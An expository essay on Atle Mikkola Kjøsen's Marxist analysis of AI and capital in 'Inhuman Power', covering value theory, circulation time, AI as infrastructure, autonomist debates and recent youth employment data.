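# Atle Mikkola Kjøsen's Marxist analysis of AI, capital and AGI in "Inhuman Power"

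## Kjøsen, the book and the Marxist terms it uses

Atle Mikkola Kjøsen is a media scholar at Western University in Canada who applies Karl Marx's economic theory to logistics, retailing and artificial intelligence. With Nick Dyer-Witheford and James Steinhoff, also of Western, he wrote *Inhuman Power* (2019), a Marxist account of AI and how it may change capitalism. Marx held that profit comes only from human labour. The three authors ask what happens to an economy based on human labour once machines can perceive and reason, and they take seriously the possibility that it could continue with few or no people.

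Kjøsen completed his doctorate at Western University in September 2016 under Dyer-Witheford, whose book *Cyber-Marx* had drawn him there. His dissertation, *Capital's Media*, studies the containers, distribution centres and payment systems through which goods and money move. An earlier article, *Human Material in the Communication of Capital* (2013), discusses Marx alongside the media theorist Friedrich Kittler. In 2019 Pluto Press, which published *Inhuman Power*, listed Kjøsen as an assistant professor in Western's Faculty of Information and Media Studies. At the time, Dyer-Witheford was an associate professor and Steinhoff a doctoral candidate in the same faculty. Western later announced that Dyer-Witheford would retire in June 2025.

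Kjøsen's work on AI predates his doctorate. As a student he wrote "Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?", on whether an android could create value, for a course that Dyer-Witheford taught. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation he calls it the highlight of his graduate career. The paper went online in 2013, and a German version, "Träumen Androiden vom Mehrwert?", appeared in the journal *Maske und Kothurn* in 2018. *Inhuman Power* came out in June 2019, and the Buenos Aires publisher Prometeo released a Spanish translation, *Poder inhumano*, in 2024. In their introduction to a 2021 special issue of the journal *New Proposals*, Steinhoff and Kjøsen describe the android paper and the book as part of a single effort to bring Marxism together with transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology.

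It is hard to say how much of the book is Kjøsen's own. The table of contents credits no chapter to a single author. Dyer-Witheford told the Brazilian site DigiLabour in 2019 that the book was a "synthetic collaboration" and that his co-authors might stress other parts of it. The android paper shows that Kjøsen was working on the third chapter's question, whether machines can create value, six years before the book appeared. That does not make the chapter his alone, and the claims in *Inhuman Power* are best credited to all three authors.

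### The title and the thesis

The title comes from the young Marx, who wrote in 1844 that "finally an inhuman power rules over everything". Ramírez Chaves (2026) quotes the whole passage in a review of *Poder inhumano*. Marx is describing alienation, in which a person's means of life belong to someone else, what they desire is another person's property, and their own activity has become foreign to them. He adds in parentheses that this also applies to the capitalist. "Inhuman" therefore means more than cruel. It also means that no person is in charge, not even a factory owner, who will go out of business if they refuse to cut costs.

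In their introduction, Dyer-Witheford and colleagues acknowledge that Marx did not have AI or robots in mind, but they propose reading AI as the culmination of the process he described, the point at which "the market-system assumes a life of its own". They call AI "the power of autonomous capital". They also note that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the technological singularity, when machines surpass human abilities in every respect, around 2045, which would be 201 years after Marx's line.

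Marx's passage only partly supports this conclusion. The alienated workers of 1844 have lost control of what they make and how they make it, but the factory still depends on them. The authors spend much of the book trying to argue from Marx's account of alienation to a capital that depends on workers less and less.

The authors call the present phase, in which firms adopt AI experimentally and unevenly, "actually-existing AI-capitalism". The phrase echoes "actually-existing socialism", the name that people on the left once gave to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, where the society they hoped for had arrived only in an early and faulty form. The authors allow that the present phase may last far longer than enthusiasts expect, or that it may stall and collapse as the Soviet system did. It may also lead to a much-changed capitalism or to a different kind of society. Pluto Press's summary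 of the book has none of the caution of the authors' introduction. It says that AI on its current course "will render humanity obsolete" or leave a species of transhumans working for wages until the heat death of the universe, unless a communist revolution intervenes.

The argument began at a panel in April 2017, at a Hofstra University conference on the 150th anniversary of *Capital*, and it runs through three chapters. "Means of Cognition" presents AI as a coming infrastructure, comparable to railways or electricity. "Automating the Social Factory" covers work, unemployment and conflicts around AI inside and outside the workplace. "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labour" asks whether artificial general intelligence could do what Marx thought only human workers could do. The conclusion, "Communist AI", considers what might replace privately owned AI.

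### The quarrel with the rest of the left

In the introduction, the authors argue mostly against fellow leftists. Khreiche (2020), in a *Book Review* that cites the English edition by page, reports that they object to two habits of thought, minimising AI and maximising it.

Those who minimise AI point to the low-paid people behind supposedly automatic services, who label images, clean data and watch over systems. The authors' example is the writer Astra Taylor's essay "The Automation Charade" (2018). The authors agree with Taylor that automation has an "ideological function" and that employers use the threat of it to intimidate workers (pp. 4–5). On page 32 they also grant that AI depends "for the moment" on data from a mass of networked people, but they hold that its developers aim to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour". On this view, the hidden workers are helping to build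 their own replacements.

A company that wants to shed its workers may fail to do so. Dyer-Witheford similarly conceded to DigiLabour that the sceptical view of AI held "a large part of truth" in 2019, though it might prove inadequate in the long run.

Left accelerationists hold the maximising position. They want to speed up automation and use it to build a society beyond capitalism. Khreiche names Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, Paul Mason, and Aaron Bastani as the authors' targets. The authors dispute the assumption that a technology firms developed to cut labour costs can be cleanly separated from that purpose. Dyer-Witheford added in the interview that accelerationists quote Marx's most optimistic passages and leave out his darker ones on machinery as domination.

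Ramírez Chaves, who cites the Spanish edition, says the authors accuse both camps of overlooking the threat AI poses to workers, ignoring the damage it does to nature, and trusting that faster AI development will lead peacefully to socialism. The last criticism fits only the accelerationists, because someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has no reason to expect socialism from it.

Bozkurt (2023), in a review of *Inhuman Power*, explains why the book does not take a position between the two camps. In his reading, both assume that social change follows directly from technical progress, and a compromise would keep that assumption. *Inhuman Power* treats the development of AI as a product of class struggle, competition between firms and the drive to turn things into commodities, so the same machinery can have oppressive or liberating results. It recommends "political vertigo" (p. 8) about what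 AI will be able to do and who will use it for what. This attitude was reasonable in 2019, but it makes the general thesis hard to disprove, because an AI boom and an AI bust would both be compatible with it. The more specific claims, about jobs, infrastructure and machine labour, are easier to test.

### Value, surplus value and the machine

Those claims depend on a few of Marx's terms. Value is the socially necessary labour time that a commodity represents when people exchange it. "Socially necessary" means the time that ordinary workers with ordinary equipment need, so a slow carpenter's table is worth no more than anyone else's. Workers sell employers their labour-power, the capacity to work, for a wage. The value of labour-power is the labour time needed to produce the food, housing and other goods that keep a worker fit to return the next day.

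If a worker labours 8 hours a day and produces the equivalent of her wage in 4 of them, she produces surplus value in the other 4. Her employer keeps this surplus value, which Marx regards as the source of all profit. The employer has not cheated her in the ordinary sense, since she sold her labour-power at its full value. The surplus exists because labour-power produces more value when used than it costs to buy.

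Now give her a machine that took 8,000 hours of labour to make and lasts 1,000 working days. Each day it passes on 8,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8 hours of value to the product. If we leave raw materials aside, the day's output represents:

8 (machine) + 4 (wage) + 4 (surplus) = 16 hours

The employer has used up 12 hours' worth of capital and holds goods worth 16 hours. The worker added all 4 extra hours, while the machine only passed on its own value, a day's share at a time. *Marx and the moral depreciation of technology* (Flores Morador, 2013) quotes a passage in which Marx compares a machine's wear from use to the way coins rub thin as they circulate. Machines also corrode when they stand idle, and then part of the 8,000 hours never reaches a product.

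This is why Marx calls the money spent on wages variable capital: it is the only part of the outlay that comes back larger. Machines and buildings are fixed capital. (Raw materials add no new value either, but they pass on all of theirs at once. Marx groups them with the machines as "constant" capital.)

*Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a long unsigned summary of the book, gives two reasons from Marx why employers buy machines even if machines add no value. A firm that automates before its rivals makes the same goods with less labour and still sells them at the going price, so it earns an extra profit until the others catch up. Later, when the goods workers live on become cheaper to produce, the wage represents fewer hours of labour. If it falls from 4 hours to 3, the surplus from an 8-hour day rises from 4 hours to 5.

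Each firm's sensible decision, however, shrinks the share of living labour in the total. In the example, a surplus of 4 on an outlay of 12 is a return of 33 per cent. If the same worker, on the original wage, works beside a machine that passes on 16 hours of value a day, the return is 4 on 20, or 20 per cent. (Marx calculates profit on the whole capital advanced, including the full price of the machine; the example uses the day's outlay to keep the sums small.) If there is no worker, the machine passes on only its own value and there is no surplus. On Marx's premises, then, a fully automated capitalism would have no source of profit. Kjøsen had taken up this difficulty in the android paper, and the three authors return to it in their last full chapter.

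Marx writes the movement of capital as a circuit:

M–C…P…C′–M′

An employer starts with money (M) and buys commodities (C), namely means of production and labour-power. The dots show that buying and selling pause during production (P). Production yields commodities of greater value (C′), which the employer sells for more money (M′) and so can begin again. In the example, M stands for 12 hours, and C′ and M′ for 16. The first purchase and the final sale belong to circulation. In Marx's account, buying and selling create no value, but unsold goods delay the next round, so employers have a reason to speed up circulation.

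All of this depends on the premise that only human labour adds value. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, defends the premise and attributes its unpopularity to the interests of people who live off the assets they own. That may explain some of the hostility, but it doesn't address the objection of economists who think scarcity and demand can explain prices without labour time. Kjøsen and his co-authors don't take up that objection. They keep Marx's framework and question whether the labour that creates value has to be human.

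### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Whether a machine could replace the worker in the example depends on the kind of machine. *Inhuman Power* defines AI as the ability of software to draw reasonable generalisations from limited data in a given time, according to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, which gives no page numbers for the definition. By this definition, a system is more intelligent the wider its range and the less data and time it needs. AI is distinct from robots because a robot has a body and sensors, while AI is software that needs some hardware to run on.

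Narrow AI operates within a single domain. In their introduction, Dyer-Witheford and colleagues class the AI in use in 2019 as narrow and give everyday examples such as search results, targeted advertising, bank loan decisions and the screens that border guards consult. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can act across domains and apply what it has learned in one to another. Bozkurt describes it as flexible reasoning in unfamiliar domains. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues regard artificial superintelligence, which lies beyond AGI, as even more speculative. Ramírez Chaves, citing pages 31 to 33 of the Spanish edition, presents both AGI and superintelligence as projections of where AI might go in the medium and long term. Khreiche cites the third chapter's count of 45 AGI projects worldwide, a small share of the industry at the time.

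According to Khreiche, the authors choose the term AGI over "human-level machine intelligence" because the latter brings in fixed ideas about what a human being is. Dyer-Witheford used the term more loosely in the DigiLabour interview, describing general AI as roughly equivalent to human intelligence. The choice affects the argument about value. Judging a machine by human equivalence requires first deciding which human traits count, perhaps including consciousness. Generality depends only on how wide a range of unfamiliar tasks a system can manage, so a machine could meet that standard while thinking quite differently from humans.

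## Capital as an automatic subject and the automation of circulation

The worker and her machine belong to the production stage of the circuit. In the next stage, circulation, the goods have to reach a buyer and the money has to get back to the employer. Kjøsen's early work deals with circulation, where machines can replace people without anything like general intelligence. His boldest claim about it, in the 2013 article *Human Material in the Communication of Capital*, is that capital is the subject of the economy and human beings are the material through which it passes.

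### People as carriers of economic roles

"Subject" here means whatever persists through a process and sets its direction. When a baker sells bread in order to buy shoes, the baker is the subject, and the process ends with the shoes. The circuit of capital instead starts with money and ends with more money, which can only start another round. Value persists throughout, first as money, then as machines and labour-power, then as goods. Marx writes that in this movement value "becomes transformed into an automatic subject", and Kjøsen takes this literally.

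Kjøsen argues that value has to keep changing form to grow, because money in a safe and goods in a warehouse do not grow. Each change requires somebody to act. Goods turn into money, for example, only when someone sells them and someone else buys them. Every form of value therefore sets a role that comes with instructions. Kjøsen expresses this in a heading that imitates computer code, "IF you inhabit an economic category, THEN execute its logic".

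The roles are not tied to particular people. A worker sells her labour-power, works under her employer's direction, and then becomes a buyer when she goes to a shop. The character of the person in the role also matters little. Marx has a worker tell her employer that he may be a model citizen, even a member of the society for preventing cruelty to animals, but that the thing he represents has no heart. Competition constrains kind employers as much as harsh ones.

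If anyone can fill an economic role, perhaps something other than a person can too. Kjøsen takes this idea from Friedrich Kittler's reading of Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded the mathematical theory of communication. Shannon divided every communication system into a source, a transmitter, a channel, a receiver and a destination. He specified what each part does but not what it is made of, so Kittler could say that humans, gods or technical devices might occupy the positions. Kjøsen treats economic roles the same way. His examples are supermarket self-checkout, where a machine replaces the cashier, and high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells securities in microseconds. He concludes that robots and software bots "can arguably" play the part that people now play in circulation, but he leaves open whether they could also play the worker's part in production.

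Kjøsen explicitly assumes, for the sake of argument, that production, exploitation and class struggle run "as if on autopilot". This assumption excludes strikes and boycotts, so the article cannot show that capital would keep moving without interruption. He also treats capital as a subject without a mind. In a footnote he compares it to Azathoth, the "Blind Idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, who does not know that he exists.

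Kjøsen never calls capital an artificial intelligence in the article. He mentions AI near the end, as a young science that may never match the flexibility of human thought. He comes closest when he describes the sum of all capitals as a distributed information processor, because value allocates labour among industries without anyone planning it. A year earlier, in *The Communication of Capital*, Manzerolle and Kjøsen (2012) had written of the "algorithmic qualities" of Marx's circuit. Both comparisons are about coordination, and a system can coordinate a great deal without being intelligent. The idea of capital as an alien artificial intelligence is Nick Land's, as *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* recounts. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues call AI "the power of autonomous capital", which makes AI something that capital has.

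### Do purchasing agents fill the buyer's role?

The self-checkout is a limited example because a human still does the buying. In 2026 consumers can give an AI agent access to their accounts and let it find, choose and pay for a product. This looks like the example Kjøsen needed for his argument. Whether the agent is a buyer depends on what makes someone a buyer, and the article contains two answers.

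Under one functional definition, a buyer is whoever carries out the exchange of money for goods. An AI agent that picks a kettle and confirms the order has done this, and the shop gets paid as it would if a person had clicked the button.

The other is based on ownership. In a passage that Kjøsen quotes, Marx says people in the market exist for one another as representatives "and hence owners, of commodities". Kjøsen divides the roles in circulation into commodity-owners, who sell, and money-owners, who buy. The agent owns neither the money nor the kettle. It is like a servant sent to market with the household's money, and the household is the buyer.

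By this second standard, which is closer to Marx's, today's consumer agents carry out a human buyer's order. How much of the buying they take over depends on the order. An order to buy a particular kettle leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, while an order to keep the kitchen stocked for under £80 a week lets it choose what to buy, where and when. In the second case, the human only provides the money and eats the food.

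Manzerolle and Kjøsen list the barriers that goods meet in circulation: somebody must need them, somebody must have the money to pay, and the goods must travel, which takes time. A software purchasing agent can reduce the time a shopper spends searching and paying, but it has no need for the goods and earns no wages. People still have to supply the need and the money, and those are large contributions. If a grocer's customers have lost their incomes, better purchasing software does not help the grocer.

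Kjøsen's claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Software can make the purchase, which is enough to change the form of value, but to take over the buyer's whole role, it would also have to own the money. The obvious non-human owner is a company, which holds money and makes contracts in its own name. A program that orders parts for a factory comes closer to a purchase without a human buyer than one that shops for a household, although people still own and direct the company.

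### The charge of fetishism

It is awkward to say that capital moves, accumulates or gets rid of workers, because managers are the ones who get rid of workers. Marx used the word fetishism for the way relations between people appear in a market economy as relations between things, so that a product seems to have value just as it has weight. He also attacked economists who took this appearance for nature. A theory in which capital is the subject and people are its components seems to repeat their mistake on a larger scale.

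Kjøsen himself writes in 2013 that his description "veers close to a fetishism of capital" once he has driven out the conscious human element. In his 2016 dissertation he concedes that a critic could "correctly" accuse him of this. His defence is that Marx did much the same in the second volume of *Capital*, where he wrote little about human activity because circulation really is organised as a relation between things.

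Kjøsen also quotes the political theorist Werner Bonefeld, who objected to a similar tendency in the historian Moishe Postone. Bonefeld argued that capital, however independent it appears, "presupposes human social relations as its substance". Kjøsen sympathises with Postone but accepts the point, and he adds that without class struggle there would be no accumulation. Schröter (2021), in *Critical Transhumanist Aesthetics?*, calls the notion of an automatic subject controversial but uses it to argue that capitalism was transhumanist from the start.

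The objection does not undermine part of Kjøsen's account. People who see through fetishism are still bound by it. Kjøsen says that even a militant anarchist communist is subject to the commodity's rules and will still have to pay the rent. Describing that constraint is not a mistake, and it does not even require the word "subject". Competition ruins firms that turn their capital over slowly, so the firms that remain tend to turn it over quickly.

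The description of capital as an automatic subject is harder to defend as a forecast. If capital's "drive" consists of what people do when they compete, hire and enforce contracts, it is not a separate force that could continue after those people had gone. Something else would have to do these things, and the 2013 article does not explain how it would come to do them.

### Why circulation time matters

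The pressure to speed up circulation is the most concrete part of the theory, and it needs no metaphysics. Suppose a firm spends 30 days making a batch of goods and 60 days shipping it, selling it and collecting the money. It must wait for the money before it can start the next batch, and each batch yields a surplus of 10. In a 360-day year:

360 ÷ (30 + 60) = 4 turnovers, and 4 × 10 = 40

Now faster transport and payment cut circulation to 15 days:

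360 ÷ (30 + 15) = 8 turnovers, and 8 × 10 = 80

The yearly surplus has doubled, although nobody works harder or for lower pay on any given day. The faster lorries allowed production to run for 240 days of the year instead of 120, and in Marx's theory the labour of those extra days, not the lorries, created the additional 40. This is why Manzerolle and Kjøsen, following Marx, describe circulation time as a deduction from production time.

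A real factory rarely stands idle while its goods are at sea. Instead, it finances overlapping batches. If it starts a new batch every 30 days and each costs 100, the firm with the 90-day turnover has 300 tied up at any time, while the one with the 45-day turnover has 150 on average. Both make 12 batches and a surplus of 120 a year, so the slow firm earns a return of 40 per cent and the fast one 80 per cent. The incentive is the same as in the first example, but the faster firm gains by needing less capital rather than by making more goods. Both examples assume that all the goods sell, which might not happen if every firm in the first example doubled its output.

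The limit is a circulation time of zero, which in the first example gives 12 turnovers and a surplus of 120. Marx wrote that capital necessarily strives towards this point, but that reaching it would abolish exchange and therefore capital itself. Manzerolle and Kjøsen think digital piracy gives a glimpse of this outcome. They argue that when a file can be copied at the speed of an electronic pulse, the commodity has no time to change into money, and value leaks out of the circuit.

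Piracy breaks the circuit because copying is cheap and the copier does not pay. Speed does not seem to be the cause, since a paid download arrives as fast as a pirated one and its seller gets the money. Capital could therefore get very close to zero circulation time without undermining itself, provided that somebody can enforce payment.

Manzerolle and Kjøsen's main example is contactless payment by phone, which was then just arriving in shops. The chip is technically modest, with a range of four centimetres and a speed of a few hundred kilobits a second. They were interested in the combination of payment, credit, advertising and personal data in one device that people carry everywhere. Such a device can lower several barriers to circulation at once, since advertising stimulates the need, credit supplies the missing money, and the transaction takes a moment. They expected phones to become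 tools for automating "a whole range of personalized services", which is a fair description of what consumer agents now do.

They also describe a planned transatlantic cable that would cut the transmission time between London and New York from 65 milliseconds to 59, at a time when one millisecond could be worth as much as $100 million a year to a trading firm. They call this the apotheosis of the drive to accelerate. The cable fits the turnover argument less well than the phone does, because a trader whose order arrives 6 milliseconds earlier does not bring goods to market any sooner. On Marx's premises, the trader's gain comes out of value that workers have produced elsewhere.

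### Containers, distribution centres and payment systems

Kjøsen's dissertation examines the equipment that speeds up circulation. It argues that a thing becomes one of "capital's media" when it performs transfer, storage or processing within the circulation process and for it, and that nothing is a medium by nature. A container ship is thus a machine for the company that makes its money by running it, and also a medium for the circulation of the goods on board.

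The case studies follow a commodity to market and the money from its sale back. Dockers once handled cargo piece by piece, but a standard shipping container moves between ship, train and lorry without being unpacked. The distribution center has replaced the warehouse where goods waited. At a retailer such as Walmart, the center's main task is to send goods on. At the till, a barcode scanner records what a customer bought and at what price, and the firm uses this information to position stock along the supply chain. Visa's payment system then transfers the money to the seller.

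This study is about logistics rather than AI, but its treatment of the people who work in these systems contains an idea that leads towards the later book. Kjøsen says that, from the standpoint of circulation, a person who carries goods to market on her back is a medium, just as a lorry is. Most logistics workers instead drive the lorry, operate the crane or pick the order. Kjøsen calls them the "thinking organs" of capital's media, because they give the equipment a consciousness and will that it lacks. If thinking is what people still contribute to the movement of goods, a technology that perceives and reasons would take over that contribution.

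### AI as the means of cognition

In the book's first chapter, Dyer-Witheford and colleagues extend the argument from single devices to the infrastructure of the whole economy. Marx used "general conditions of production" for what every firm in a given time and place can take for granted, including the means of communication and transport. A railway, for example, serves a manufacturer, its rivals and the farmers along the line, while a loom is part of only one manufacturer's production process.

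Dyer-Witheford and colleagues suggest that AI could join these conditions. They start from the computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI is "the new electricity". If he was right, every firm would take AI for granted, as it now does the telephone network, and AI would be more than a tool that some firms buy to replace some workers. They call AI in this role the "means of cognition", modelled on Marx's means of communication and transport.

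They present this as speculation. They note that in 2019 businesses outside the technology sector were enthusiastic about AI but spent little on it. Even the size of the industry was uncertain. One firm estimated the industry's revenue at $126 billion for 2015, while another estimated worldwide spending on AI at $19.1 billion for 2018.

*Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* uses chatbots as its example of how the change might happen. A chatbot can replace a web shop's menus or a technical help service, so that dealing with a firm online becomes as easy as talking to someone. It can also learn from these conversations and take on new tasks. In the terms of the 2013 article, the chatbot performs part of the seller's role, and a shop that adopts one shortens the time between a customer's question and the sale.

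The example still holds. A typical chatbot of 2019 answered a limited range of questions for one company. The general-purpose models of 2026 also write software and carry out long tasks, and one model can serve thousands of unrelated firms, much as a power station does. The comparison with electricity is imperfect because two models given the same instruction may do different things, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever supplies it. A firm that changes AI supplier therefore has to test its systems again, which gives suppliers a hold on their customers that a power company lacks. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter on the AI market by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, lists locking customers into existing ecosystems among the ways in which these companies protect their position.

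### Oligopoly and open models

A general condition of production can have private owners, as railways often did. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues name six American companies that led the AI industry in 2019: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. They attribute this dominance chiefly to the huge quantities of data that search engines, shops and social networks collect from their users, which machine learning systems train on. IBM is their exception, because it had a famous AI system, Watson, but no such stream of data. It had to take over smaller firms to get medical data, and in 2018 it laid off many of the staff in its health division.

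An obvious objection to their explanation is that much of the industry's software was free. Programmers shared tools and improved them together, and companies released code too. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues reply that this work flows towards the large firms' platforms anyway. In a passage Khreiche quotes, they say that corporations once thought open source "dangerously subversive" but have come to value it as "robust no-cost programming", a recruiting ground and a way to attract users. Google's Android, for example, has open code, and the phones that run it supply Google with data for advertising and for training AI.

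The open-weight models of 2026 are a harder test of this reply than free programming tools were. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on their own machines without paying its maker or sending it any data. The owner therefore can't count on getting money or data back from users, as it can with Android. Chinese companies outside the circle of six also publish such models, so American firms cannot decide on their own who gets access to capable AI.

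Other parts of the oligopoly argument are more convincing. Few organisations can afford the computing power needed to train a leading model. The AI Now Institute's *Executive Summary* attributes the dominance of Google, Meta and Microsoft to infrastructure and money as well as data, which describes 2026 better than the emphasis on data alone. Users of open weights also need chips, and many will rent them from the same large cloud companies. A company that publishes one model may keep the next one to itself, and few of the people who can download and adapt the published model could produce its successor.

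Open weights weaken the claim that a few firms control the use of AI, but leave largely intact the claim that they control its production. They also support the book's other thesis, because a model that any business can download and build on is closer to a general condition of production than one its owner can withdraw. The book's account of corporate generosity is harder to test because it is consistent both with a company releasing a model to attract users and with a company withholding one to protect its property. Clear evidence against that account would be a leading model that a public or cooperative body had trained, and could keep improving, on its own computers.

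## Work, surplus populations and the case for communist AI

Workers have some power over the people who own the machines because they can stop working, and an employer who cannot replace them has to negotiate. The second chapter of *Inhuman Power*, "Automating the Social Factory", is largely about how long workers will keep this power as AI develops. It argues mainly against autonomist Marxists, who hold that capital can never free itself from living labour and so always remains open to resistance.

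Autonomism grew out of *operaismo* ("workerism"), a current that formed around Italian factory struggles in the early 1960s. Mario Tronti argued in 1964 that workers struggle first and capitalists develop production in response, the reverse of what Marxists had assumed. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, traces the tradition to Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who in 2017 urged people to take over fixed capital rather than reject technology, arguing that human minds and bodies had developed together with machines. The autonomist feminist Silvia Federici disagreed. She pointed out that little housework or care work had been automated, and she looked for emancipation outside technology.

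### Class composition and the social factory

Autonomists analyse the contest between workers and employers in terms of "class composition", which has a technical and a political side. Technical composition is how employers organise work, including the division of labour, the machinery and the pace. Political composition is how workers organise themselves, through unions, parties and strikes, or less formally through sabotage and absenteeism. An assembly line, for example, brings thousands of people into one plant and stops when one section stops, which puts car workers in a strong position. Employers then try to undermine that position. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* lists three ways they did so from the 1970s: installing robots, moving production to low-wage countries and shifting money into finance.

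The "social factory" extends this analysis beyond the workplace. The circuit of capital also depends on schools, shops and warehouses, and on households, where women do most of the unpaid work of raising and feeding workers. People can therefore resist it in any of these places. From the 1990s some autonomists saw the same potential for resistance in digital networks. They located Marx's "general intellect", the knowledge of a whole society, in the people cooperating online. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues take Marx to have meant knowledge that capital has removed from workers and built into machines. Dyer-Witheford admitted to DigiLabour that he had contributed to the optimistic reading himself. He thinks conditions changed once Google, Amazon and Facebook had consolidated their position and their hold on users' data.

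The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because capital can depend on labour in more than one way. On Marx's premises, capital as a whole needs living labour for its surplus value. A strike relies on one employer's immediate need for a particular group of workers. Software that keeps a call centre running through a strike takes away its staff's bargaining power, even if capital as a whole still depends on human labour. The autonomists could therefore be right that capital in general needs labour but wrong about what workers can win.

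In 2019 the AI industry had a sharply divided workforce. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues cite an estimate that only 22,000 people with doctorates could do AI research and applied work. The AI laboratory DeepMind spent $138 million on 400 staff in 2016, an average of $345,000 each. People in countries such as India, Indonesia and Venezuela cleaned data for low pay. Verso's *The Mechanical Turk*, an essay on Amazon's online market for small tasks, describes workers who move in and out of employment with each task.

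According to Khreiche, the authors think the highly paid experts, like the data cleaners who are helping to build their own replacements, may be "working themselves out of a job" (p. 79). A scientist who automates the design of models, for example, makes part of her own work unnecessary. But she is better placed to resist than the data cleaner, because she can bargain with her skills while they are scarce, whereas the data cleaner can already be undercut by someone in another country.

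The chapter also has a section called "Heptagon of Struggles", which grew out of a 2018 conference in Toronto on resistance in the platform economy, as Dyer-Witheford and colleagues note in their acknowledgements. Dyer-Witheford listed the seven struggles for DigiLabour:

- workers under algorithmic management, such as warehouse staff, couriers and online data workers, against surveillance, faster work and low wages
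- technology employees against their firms' work for the military, immigration authorities and border police
- campaigners against state and corporate surveillance, including facial recognition
- activists against racial and gender discrimination by algorithms in hiring, policing and welfare
- movements against corporate control of the data that "smart cities" generate
- users who leave social networks because of propaganda and disinformation
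- the general "techlash" against the largest firms, with demands for regulation, antitrust action and other forms of ownership

Only the people in the first two groups can press their demands by refusing to work. The rest act as citizens, residents or users, and automation does not take away their ability to vote or sue. The list therefore gives more reason for hope than the chapter's argument about labour. But Dyer-Witheford conceded that none of these movements necessarily makes opposition to corporate AI its central demand.

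### How investment in machines produces a surplus population

Marx thought that capitalism regularly produces more workers than it employs. His argument, in chapter 25 of *Capital*, turns on the organic composition of capital, the ratio of constant capital (machines, buildings and materials) to variable capital (wages). Suppose that a country's employers have a capital of 1,000, spend half of it on wages and pay each worker 10:

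1,000 × 50% ÷ 10 = 50 workers

They reinvest their profits until their capital has doubled. Competition has meanwhile forced them to buy more machinery, so that wages now take only a fifth of the total:

2,000 × 20% ÷ 10 = 40 workers

The organic composition has risen from 1 to 4, and ten people have lost their jobs although capital has grown. They are surplus to what capital needs, even if other people need their work. Their competition for the remaining jobs holds wages down, and employers can hire them in the next boom.

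If capital had tripled instead, the same calculation would give 60 jobs. Employment falls only when the wage share shrinks faster than capital grows, and Marx's logic alone is not enough to predict which will happen. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* reports an objection from the autonomist George Caffentzis, who thinks a higher organic composition in one sector always brings a lower one in another. He points to the service jobs that have multiplied since the 1980s.

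If AI becomes general infrastructure, as the book's first chapter suggests, it will reach the service sector too, and workers who lose their jobs will have fewer places to go. This is the main thing AI adds to Marx's argument. The authors also expect governments to use AI on the surplus population, to administer benefits and medical care and to direct policing. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that a general crisis of employment might come as a "slow tsunami", mixed with ordinary booms and recessions, rather than as a sudden collapse.

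The AI industry fits the first half of Marx's argument well. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, Timcke (2026) finds that AI companies spend far more on computing and energy than on labour, and infers that organic composition is rising rapidly, but warns that the leading firms publish no audited accounts. Timcke reads the investment boom as a response to weak profits elsewhere, sustained by speculation. If that is right, a crash could put people out of work before automation does. However, this would be the familiar kind of unemployment, and little evidence of whether capital can do without workers.

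### Employment data from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used its monthly records to compare jobs with high and low exposure to AI. After controlling for shocks to individual firms, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other work by September 2025. Employment of experienced workers was stable. In their August 2026 revision, with data to June, young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers.

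The 19 per cent gap is relative to the less-exposed group. If that group's employment had grown from 100 to 110, the exposed group's would have fallen from 100 to about 89. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly substitutes for people's work, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy.

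They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than among ADP's clients.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the Current Population Survey, the US government's household survey. They compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase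 in 2026.

Both results can be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop doesn't appear in the exposed occupation in the payroll data, but Fairlie and Wu count her as employed. A household survey also covers far fewer young graduates than payroll records of millions of workers, so it can miss a modest effect.

French data show a similar change in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

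The largest and least certain figure in circulation comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would imply. Because this figure only measures the gap from a pre-pandemic trend, it cannot separate the effects of AI from those of higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom, as the report's researchers acknowledge. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This pattern is closer to what Caffentzis would predict than to a general surplus population.

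The studies support the claim that employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, which is a smaller claim than the book's. They do not show that these people have become surplus to capital, because many have found other jobs. Evidence of a lasting surplus would be an economy-wide fall in employment that continues after a recession ends, with few displaced workers finding jobs in other sectors. At this stage, a "slow tsunami" and an ordinary technological change would both look unremarkable.

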